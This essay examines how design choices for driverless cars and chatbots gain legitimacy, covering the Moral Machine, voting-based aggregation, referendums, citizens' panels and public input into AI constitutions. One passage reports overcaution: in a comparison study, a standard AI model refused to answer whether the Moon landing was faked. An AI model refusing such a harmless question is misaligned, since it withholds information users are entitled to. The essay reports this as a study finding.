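Adoption by parliament comes much closer than a panel's approval to making an engineer's decision legitimate. The ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is now a law that elected representatives passed, and people who oppose it can campaign to repeal it. An engineer who follows it can cite that law as well as the commission's judgement. This applies only to the rules parliament adopted. It did not adopt the ban on offsetting victims, which remains the advice of the commission's 14 members.

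The commission acknowledged this limit on at least one subject. When it was asked, in effect, whether manufacturers or a neutral organisation should run the servers that receive data from cars, it replied that this was a matter for parliament, not an ethics commission. How much extra travel time to accept in order to prevent injuries seems at least as political. Neither the commission's rules nor section 1e sets a rate for this trade-off, so a fleet could comply whether it made every unprotected left turn or avoided the worst junctions.

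## Can votes or surveys settle a design choice?

People who share the road with autonomous vehicles could decide for themselves how much extra travel time to accept for fewer injuries, by answering a survey or voting. Either way, someone has to turn many different answers into one rule. Doing this by a fixed method, such as counting votes or averaging, is called preference aggregation. The best-known attempt to use it for autonomous vehicles grew out of an online game.

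### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Each group had between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a girl, an elderly man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Each session had 13 dilemmas, of which one was entirely random and 12 tested preferences about gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The site also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing.

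Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, though less strongly.

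Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three broad clusters based on their results. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, than in the "Southern" one, which included Latin America and France. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality tended to favour high-status characters more strongly. A single global rule would therefore go against the preferences of many respondents in some regions.

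The respondents had chosen to visit the site, so they did not represent the populations of their countries. Awad and colleagues thought the respondents probably resembled the internet-connected people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, and warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. But they thought the public should have a say, because such decisions "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists". They pointed out that the preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German commission's ban on distinguishing people by age. They thought a government could still keep the ban, but would have to explain why and expect a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

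### From clicks to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that could make such choices itself. Three members of this team also worked on the 2018 study. They meant the system only for dilemmas in which a car had no technical way to avoid harm and the law gave no answer. It works in four steps:

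1. **Collect choices.** The researchers took 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.
2. **Model each person.** They described every outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many characters of each type it involved. A person's preferences became a list of 23 weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the outcome's score, *β·x*.
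3. **Average the models.** They averaged all 1.3 million lists of weights into one.
4. **Decide.** In a new dilemma, the system scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

In the second step, the model assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher score but sometimes don't. The probability that someone prefers *x* to *z* is

Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are the same. The software looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

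Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the fourth step gives the same kind of answer as an election. They treated the average model as an electorate whose members rank the outcomes in different ways. Any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, would then accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. Many common rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. A car with a fraction of a second to act could therefore choose the highest-scoring outcome without counting a million votes.

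They first tested the method on simulated voters, whose true preferences they knew. With 30 choices from each of 20 voters, the learned models produced the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time. With 100 choices from each, the figure rose to 92.4%.

For the Moral Machine data, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good substitute for a vote among the models, but these figures don't measure how often the system would agree with a vote among the actual people, which nobody has held. Each individual model had 23 weights but only fourteen choices to estimate them from, and the researchers acknowledged that this might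 not be enough for truly accurate models. They pointed to later work that improved predictions by learning from many people's answers together.

### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton asked how this kind of averaging affects people who disagree with the majority. They imagined a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same preferences. Real groups are more varied, but the simplification isolates the effect of the averaging.

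Suppose, for example, that there are two features, the first measuring how far an outcome favours pedestrians over passengers and the second how far it keeps the car in its lane. A majority of 75% cares only about protecting pedestrians, so its weights are (1, 0). The other 25% cares only about keeping the car in its lane, so its weights are (0, 1). Drawn as arrows on a graph, the two sets of weights are at 90 degrees to each other.

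The difference between the two outcomes in a dilemma can also be drawn as an arrow from one outcome to the other. Suppose this arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. A group prefers the outcome the arrow points to if the arrow is within 90 degrees of the group's own. The share of dilemmas in which the two groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. That angle is 90 degrees here, so they disagree in half of all dilemmas.

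The average weights are 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). This arrow is only 18.4 degrees from the majority's. The minority's share of the disputes is

(angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups) = 18.4 ÷ 90 = 20.5%.

So a quarter of the population wins about a fifth of the disputes. The gap between its share of the population and its share of wins widens when the groups disagree more. Suppose the minority mostly wants to protect passengers and cares somewhat about lanes, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5). Its arrow is at 150 degrees to the majority's, and the groups disagree in 83% of dilemmas. The average is about (0.53, 0.125), which is 13.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 13.2 ÷ 150, or 8.8%, of the disputes. The two groups' weights on the first feature partly cancel out, but the majority's larger share keeps the average close to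 its own arrow.

Averaging is no worse for minorities than majority voting. The minority still wins 8.8% of disputes, whereas it could expect to win none if a separate majority vote decided each dilemma. But averaging gives the people who disagree most much less than an equal share of influence, even though it looks like an equal compromise.

People could also lie about their preferences. In the 90-degree example, the majority could report weights of (0.94, −0.33), pretending that it wants cars to leave their lanes. Averaged with the minority's honest (0, 1), this gives (0.71, 0), which points where the majority wanted, so the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also found that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report.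 With a 25% minority, a stable outcome exists whenever the angle between the groups is below about 160 degrees, as it is in both examples. At larger angles, at least one group could always gain by changing its report.

This proof assumes that people can report their weights directly and know roughly what everyone else wants. Visitors to the Moral Machine only chose between pictures and had nothing to gain by lying. They might behave differently if their answers determined how cars drove, especially if a carmaker or campaign group told them which answers would help their side.

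Other methods avoid some of these problems. One picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 25% minority would then have a 25% chance of getting its way, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. But Feffer and colleagues note the old complaint that this leaves too much to chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested rules that share out wins over a series of decisions. On Moral Machine data, five such rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among voters than methods that favoured the majority. Sharing out wins seems a good way to decide where a charity's deliveries go each day. It is harder to defend for decisions about crashes, because a car might spare a pedestrian one day and hit one in the same situation the next, when it was the other group's turn to win.

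### Does a survey authorise anyone?

Even a perfectly proportional method would not give a pedestrian who never answered the survey a reason to accept its result. Noothigattu and colleagues call the Moral Machine's visitors "voters", but the site's original purpose was to learn how people judge these dilemmas, not to choose rules for cars. If an opinion poll predicted an election perfectly, the leading candidate would still have no right to take office without the election. People who disliked the survey's average result also could not campaign to repeal it, as Germans can campaign to repeal their law on autonomous driving.

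In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, agree that ethical trade-offs should be left to "policy experts, rather than resolved by referendum". They think surveys can show those experts what citizens value, break a tie when the experts disagree, and indicate when a policy will need careful explanation. The team's Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, compares this "modest yet valuable" role to that of opinion polls and public comment periods.

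This is a convincing defence of surveys as evidence, but it means dropping any claim that a survey can authorise a decision. Someone else has to decide, and policy experts would need a mandate as much as the German commission did. Survey answers can also inform moral reasoning, for instance in reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

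Another objection is that respondents judged situations no real car would face. The site told them with certainty who each character was and who would die, whereas a real car has only probabilities. Awad and colleagues reply that simple cases reveal general principles, while a realistic crash involves so many details that people's answers would apply only to that crash.

A principle drawn from simple cases may not tell engineers what to build. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who both want to save the most lives. One wants to train the car's software on many examples of unavoidable crashes, so that it hits the smaller group. The other objects that this would leave less training for ordinary driving and could cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall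 may sometimes hit five people instead of one. A survey that asked only about the crash would then lead the team to choose the wrong design.

Awad and colleagues describe a more realistic problem, in which a car's position in its lane shifts small risks between its passengers and cyclists. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and Program B would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs reduce total deaths from 100 to 20, but nearly all of Program B's victims are cyclists. The researchers say the Moral Machine's data are a useful starting point for studying such choices but do not settle them. The data also cannot show how much travel time to give up to prevent an injury, because the game did not include that trade-off.

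Respondents also had little reason to think hard or to hear what anyone else thought. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some were poorly informed or careless, but expect much of this noise to average out. That is plausible for random errors, but averaging would not remove errors that most people share, such as overestimating how well a car can tell a doctor from a homeless person.

Their better reply is a project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible deliveries, and many answered up to 100 questions. Models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These people knew the work and dealt with its results, and a charity is normally entitled to decide where its own deliveries go. A carmaker that surveyed the public would have no similar right over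 the streets. Feffer and colleagues also recommend giving people with conflicting values a chance to talk, which panels of ordinary citizens are designed to do.

### Would a majority vote for discrimination?

Noothigattu and colleagues used 23 numbers, including counts of male and female characters, executives and homeless people, so preferences about gender and status went into the average. Whatever a survey finds, the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life without discrimination on grounds such as sex or property.

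The public may be less prejudiced than the Moral Machine made it look. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain a simpler version of the dilemmas. Some participants had to choose which group to save, as in the Moral Machine, and 87.7% saved women over men. Others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

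People may have chosen the equal option because it did not mention killing and so sounded more pleasant. To test this, the researchers ran a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

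These results are good evidence that most people in the two countries don't want cars to discriminate by sex. They also show how much a question's wording can change a survey's outcome. A government could claim overwhelming support for saving women by using the first version, or for equality by using the second.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding legal and ethical principles as limits, and using the average to settle only what those principles leave open. This would prevent the worst results, and resembles how constitutions limit elected parliaments. But someone would have to choose the limits, and if the average were used to choose them, they could not yet constrain that choice.

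### The choices that come before the count

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that this difficulty is general. Developers turn to public preferences because people disagree about which moral theory is right. But the developers still have to decide whose preferences count, how to measure and weigh them, and which rule combines them. Each choice can change the result, so each needs a moral justification. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that aggregation only moves the moral decision, often to a place where it is harder to see.

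In the left-turn example, the same survey answers can lead to different designs, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose a city asks residents how many extra hours of travel they would accept to prevent one injury, and 60% answer 50,000 while 40% answer 500,000. If the city uses the median, 50,000, the cars make every left turn, because even avoiding the worst junctions adds 67,000 hours per injury prevented. If it uses the mean, 230,000, the cars avoid the worst junctions but make the remaining turns, because avoiding those would add 600,000 hours per injury prevented.

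The median gives people little reason to exaggerate, while someone who wanted more caution could raise the mean by answering 50 million. But the mean reflects how strongly people feel, if they answer honestly. Choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness that is not in the data. The city would also have to decide whether to include commuters who live elsewhere and children who walk to school.

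Researchers make similar choices when they prepare the data. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) applied voting rules to several moral principles, using answers from 51,122 Moral Machine respondents. To apply the principle of saving as many years of life as possible, the researchers assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and the elderly 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving one child therefore counted as much as saving three elderly people. They found that the outcome depended heavily on how they formulated the principles.

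Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many common voting rules agree on the winner, but only after everyone's preferences have been combined into a single average model. Their proof seems to make the choice of rule less important, but the averaging has already determined how much influence a minority gets, as Feffer and colleagues' results show. If the city held a vote on which rule to use, it would also need a rule for counting that vote.

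Baum and Slavkovik would still let designers consult people, but they want the moral assumptions behind any method to be explicit and open to challenge and revision. They also argue that some matters should be left to individuals, however the majority votes. Their argument applies to elections as well, since every election depends on earlier decisions about who may vote and how to count the votes. But in an established democracy, those decisions are usually written into law before a dispute begins, and citizens can try to change them. A company that designs its own survey can choose the respondents, the question and the rule for combining answers after seeing which combination suits it.

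### A binding vote on a finished reactor

Austria once put an engineering project to a vote under rules of this kind. By 1978 it had finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, west of Vienna. In July the National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed a law allowing the plant to start operating, and on November 5 voters decided whether that law should take effect. According to Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998), this was the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

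The plant's opponents won with 50.47% of the vote. The margin was about 30,000 out of nearly 3.2 million valid votes, according to the figures in Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. About 64% of the electorate took part, so fewer than a third of those eligible voted against the plant.

Even so, the vote settled whether Zwentendorf would operate. The plant never started, and in December parliament banned the production of electricity from nuclear fission. In 1985 the owners agreed to liquidate the company. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to the plant's own website.

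Supporters of the plant lost by a tiny margin, but they had better reasons to accept the result than anyone has to accept an average of Moral Machine answers. They knew in advance the question and what would follow from each answer. Each had one vote, and afterwards they could campaign to change the law. An engineer who was sure the plant was safe could still accept that the voters were entitled to keep it closed.

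The vote could not show why people had rejected the plant. According to the House of Austrian History, the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost. The opposition People's Party, which had earlier supported the plant, turned against it, and its members campaigned especially hard. A general election was only months away. People could therefore have voted against Zwentendorf because they feared an accident, opposed all nuclear power, or wanted to get rid of Kreisky. Parliament went on to ban nuclear power in general, although people had voted only on whether to start up this plant.

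Voters also could not say how safe a reactor would have to be, or whether they would have accepted this one with changes. The engineers had already made their design choices and the country had spent most of the money, so the only options were to run the plant or abandon it. A vote before construction would have left more choices open and wasted less money, though voters would have known less about what they were getting.

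A yes-or-no question can also produce a result that most voters dislike. Suppose 35% of a city's voters want robotaxis to make all unprotected left turns, 40% want the cars to avoid them only at the worst junctions, and 25% want the cars to avoid them everywhere. The ballot question is whether to ban all unprotected left turns. If the middle group prefers no restriction to a complete ban, the ban fails by 75% to 25%. The cars then make every turn, although 65% of voters wanted them to make fewer. Whoever wrote the question would have influenced the result more than any voter.

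The city could avoid this by putting all three options on the ballot, but it could not put every software setting to a vote. Few voters would have known about settings such as the one-second delay in Tempe. A referendum is better suited to a question such as whether robotaxis may operate in the city, which voters can understand without knowing how the cars work.

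## Can panels of ordinary citizens judge technical questions?

A citizens' panel gives a few people the time and evidence that most referendum voters lack, so they might be able to judge details that would not fit on a ballot paper. One of the first serious trials of this idea concerned genetic research.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes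 of Health (NIH) built on this approach in its guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1, roughly an ordinary laboratory, to P4, for the most hazardous work.

The scientists showed unusual restraint by pausing their own research before it had hurt anyone. But the question at Asilomar was how to do the experiments safely, and many of the scientists who answered it wanted to do those experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. People who lived near the laboratories had no part in the decision.

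In Cambridge, Massachusetts, some neighbours objected when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The city council held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

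The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. Some people had urged him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he wrote in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) that he had rejected this because it would tend to create antagonism. The Harvard Crimson reported that he instead appointed nine laypeople and gave them two months to advise on whether the city should permit the research. None was a research scientist, though several worked in public health. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business, and the other members included a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer.

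Over about five months, the board's members heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a debate modelled on a trial, with themselves as the jury. In January 1977 they recommended that the research continue in P3 laboratories, with more safeguards than the NIH required.

The council voted on the proposals the next month. Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to ban the research completely, but his amendment failed, and all nine councillors, including him, then approved the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The ordinance prohibited P4 work in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, it also went beyond the NIH guidelines by requiring safety training and by putting representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that reviewed experiments. A new citizens' committee then oversaw the research. In December 1977 three members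 of the original board advised it on how to do so (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

### What the lay board changed

The board let Harvard and MIT do most of what they wanted, so it had a modest effect on the experiments and a larger one on who took part in the decisions. Technicians, who would probably be the first people infected by anything that escaped from a flask, gained a place on the review committees. The council had also asked whether the research should be allowed in the city at all, and the mayor's amendment shows that refusal was a real possibility.

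There is good evidence that the board's members understood what they were judging. The Harvard Crimson reported that they earned praise from both George Wald, a leading critic of the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department. The hazards turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. With hindsight, some of the board's extra precautions were probably unnecessary, but so were some that scientists had chosen at Asilomar.

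The board also had a lot of help from scientists, who had already sorted the experiments by risk and described what each level of containment involved. Its members could therefore ask whether P3 was good enough without having to devise it themselves. A similar board in Tempe could have questioned Uber's braking delay only if someone had told it about the delay.

### A day on driverless cars

Public debates about autonomous vehicles have involved more people for much less time. The French organisation Missions Publiques brought together more than 350 citizens in five French cities on January 27, 2018, according to its page *Autonomous mobility and vehicles*. Its *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles* describes an international round in 2019, with nearly 700 participants in Singapore, Europe and North America.

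The participants spent a full day in six sessions, with written information and four videos, according to slides by Missions Publiques (2019). One of the four main results the organisers drew from the session in Lille concerned cost to individuals and to the community. Researchers who begin with unavoidable crashes could easily miss that concern, though an engineer can't work out from it how a car should drive.

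The French debate had some influence on public bodies. Cerema, a state agency that advises on transport and planning, used lessons from it in a publication about public authorities' role in introducing driverless vehicles. This may have affected how local officials think about the cars, but that falls well short of changing a design choice. The participants had discussed the future of mobility in general, so even a willing company would have found little in their advice to apply to its software.

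The organisers' framing may also have limited what people could say. Missions Publiques (2019) described the international debates as asking citizens how the "revolution in mobility will be rolled out" where they lived, which assumes that it will be. The Mobile Lives Forum's *Citizen debate* lists a government ministry, the insurer Allianz, Airbus and the transport operator Keolis among the French debate's partners. Several of these partners might profit from driverless transport, so participants had reason to ask who had written the questions. The partners' involvement doesn't prove that anyone slanted the discussion, and it meant the results could reach people able to use them.

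Barbin's complaint that consultation mainly serves to make an innovation acceptable applies here. The British government put "acceptability" in the title of its own consultation on connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which it evaluated in *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019). A panel can avoid this problem if it is allowed to recommend against the technology, as Cambridge's board was.

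### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

AI companies have asked citizens for something closer to a design choice. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude could answer the same question in many ways, and its training determines which kind of answer it tends to give. Part of Anthropic's training method uses a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model compares possible answers against the principles, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind that fits them better. Anthropic's staff compiled the standard list themselves, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

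In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, drew up another list with 1,002 American adults (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's standard list. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles could not meet, which left 275 statements.

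They did not simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying its support in one group by its support in the other:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

If group A contains 80% of the participants, a statement with 95% support in group A and 40% in group B has 84% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in each group has 86% support overall and scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so they would have kept the statement with even support and dropped the one that divided the groups.

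The score protects a minority much better than averaging people's answers to the Moral Machine does. But it does this by leaving out statements people disagree about, and the remaining statements can still conflict. Huang and colleagues left the model to handle those conflicts. If a city used the same process for robotaxis, "protect pedestrians" and "don't waste passengers' time" might both pass easily, and engineers would still have to decide how much delay to accept to make pedestrians safer.

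Letting the public set only the broad aims has the same problem. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya et al. (2024) had members of the public set objectives for AI answers about mental health, while experts wrote the detailed rules. At least 96% of the US public (±2 percentage points) supported the objectives, but whoever writes the rules still decides the trade-offs.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles. About half the ideas in the lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and was more likely to describe good behaviour than to prohibit bad behaviour. The resulting models differed in several ways:

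- **Ability.** They did equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
- **Bias.** The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.
- **Harmlessness.** Human raters slightly preferred the standard model. Its lead of 22 points on the Elo scale, which was originally designed for ranking chess players, corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers' abstract treats the models as equivalent here, though the difference was just statistically significant.
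- **Controversial topics.** Asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public's model seemed to decline more often to give opinions on political questions.

These differences show that public input can change a product, but the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed the public's principles. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, a released model, and credited this research as the source.

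Polis is only partly a form of deliberation. Participants read one another's statements but did not question experts or discuss their disagreements. Most probably spent far less time on the task than Cambridge's board did. Huang and colleagues recommend more time for deliberation, especially in communities with little experience of AI.

### What OpenAI accepted and declined

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec.

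The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, so it may have based its rankings partly on what people would like and not only on the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and the participants never reviewed the Spec itself.

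Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that the Spec already allowed the model to write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial changes that many participants wanted: letting the model tailor political content to particular audiences and letting it write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting and postponed the second until it had done more research and product work.

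OpenAI had good reasons for caution. Someone comparing four answers to one prompt judges whether each answer is useful, and has little reason to think about a campaign that sends millions of tailored messages. OpenAI noted that participants had not weighed erotica against children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. It also never asked them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. A longer process, with evidence about these dangers, might have produced different advice.

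OpenAI reversed its position on erotica twice in the following months. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer it to adults. He wrote in reply to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By late March 2026 the company had dropped the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) links the retreat to problems in testing and a new focus on business customers. Dropping the feature may have been wise, but OpenAI made each decision itself, and the participants who had wanted the feature could not hold the company to its announcement.

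In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same study with about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria themselves. In a follow-up with 982 people, answers that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The full dataset preserves conflicting views, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and often reflects the dominant perspectives. The researchers stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

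OpenAI has kept the final decision over its Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone who works there may propose a change, and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October, it repeated that it writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users may direct its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

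### Small panels and large samples

A panel small enough for everyone to talk can easily leave out whole groups. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of a city. If the city drew nine residents at random, the chance of choosing no wheelchair users would be 0.95⁹, or 63%. With 100 residents it would be only 0.6%, but 100 people cannot all question the same engineer in one afternoon. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but must then decide which groups matter for the question.

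Sullivan picked people who were already active in Cambridge life rather than selecting members at random. That may have helped the board work well, but residents with less time or fewer connections had little chance of a place. The AI companies' larger samples also left people out. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials that included them had produced poor data. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Both filters made the answers easier to use, but they excluded people whom a chatbot can still affect.

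### When the sponsor can say no

Public participation is advisory, rather than binding, if the sponsor may set the result aside. OpenAI's exercise was advisory, and so was Cambridge's, since the council could have rejected every recommendation. But Cambridge's board advised an elected council with the power to regulate laboratories in the city. The council could give the board's recommendations authority, as the German parliament did for some of the ethics commission's rules. OpenAI's participants advised a company whose right to decide for other people was in question, and their advice could not give it that right.

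If OpenAI had promised to adopt whatever its participants preferred, it could not have picked only the convenient suggestions, but about 1,000 people would then have set the rules for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, who had not chosen those people. Random selection would have been fairer, because it gives everyone the same chance of taking part, but it would not have given the participants authority over everyone else. Courts also draw jurors at random, but a jury's verdict binds people because the law gives juries that power.

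A government can have a citizens' panel develop a proposal and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens, most of them drawn at random, to review its voting system, and promised to hold a referendum on any new system they proposed. The members studied the subject for most of a year and were able to produce a serious proposal for change. In 2005 more than 57% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required.

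Advice can improve a decision without authorising it. Through advisory exercises, Cambridge's laboratories gained technicians on their review committees, and Claude gained a principle about disability that Anthropic's staff had not included. A company could hardly release a product if a legislature had to approve its every decision, so it should seek good advice on the decisions it makes itself. The danger is that it will present the advice as permission. OpenAI described increasing the legitimacy of its decisions as a key goal of its 2025 work, though it also warned that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

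Suppose a robotaxi company convened 100 residents, showed them the figures for left turns, and followed their recommendation to avoid those turns at the worst junctions. Its cars would probably suit the city better. But the next year, to please new investors, the company could resume the turns without asking anyone. If the city had the power to make the recommendation an ordinance and did so, the company would first have to persuade the council to repeal it.

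## What would public reason require of a design choice?

A city council can bind a robotaxi company with an ordinance that the council could never justify to some of the people it affects. Suppose most voters ride in robotaxis and few cycle, and the council lets the cars pass within inches of bicycles to save time. The cyclists had their votes and lost, but they could fairly complain that nobody had given them a reason they could accept. Public reason would entitle them to such a reason, because it requires rules that bind everyone to rest on considerations all reasonable citizens could accept.

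### A political problem or a moral one?

Himmelreich had already argued in 2018 for applying political philosophy to unavoidable crashes. He concluded that because people disagree deeply about moral theories, autonomous vehicles mainly pose a political problem, and a society needs something like a compromise. He told general readers that these questions concern everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on the answers.

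Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that a rule for automated vehicles needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. Nearly everyone accepts laws against murder and theft, which rest partly on moral arguments, so basing a rule on a moral argument need not make it unpopular. If a society endorses an immoral rule, the rule's immorality is still a reason to reject it.

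One of Keeling's examples shows how a popular principle could go wrong. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake and let the skid continue, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. A rule that cars must always minimise harm would require the car to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because doing harm seems to differ morally from allowing it. People who voted for "minimise harm" might never have imagined such a case.

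This is a strong objection to adding up preferences and building whatever design the total favors. It is weaker against Himmelreich's 2020 position that nobody should decide how far a majority may force others to comply by counting opinions. It also leaves his original problem unsolved. A committed utilitarian may think that the car should ram the motorcyclist, and a government can't justify overruling her simply by declaring her moral theory false.

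### Starting from what people share

In 2021 Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt combined the two positions, agreeing with Keeling that a rule needs a moral justification and with Himmelreich that no single moral outlook can supply it. The justification has to start from an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for political commitments that people with different moral outlooks share, each for their own reasons. For example, a follower of Kant may support a prohibition on treating people as objects because such treatment violates their dignity, while a utilitarian may support it because societies that respect it are happier.

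Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the shared commitments.** This takes sociology as well as philosophy. Existing law is a good source, and surveys such as the Moral Machine can provide limited evidence.
2. **Gather the ones that bear on the choice.** Some are obvious, such as a right to travel. Others may emerge only when people think about particular cases.
3. **Revise them until they cohere.** Commitments that sound fine separately may conflict, and none is immune to change. Different revisions produce different systems of commitments.
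4. **Adopt the rule that belongs to the most plausible system.** The result stays open to revision if people learn something new.

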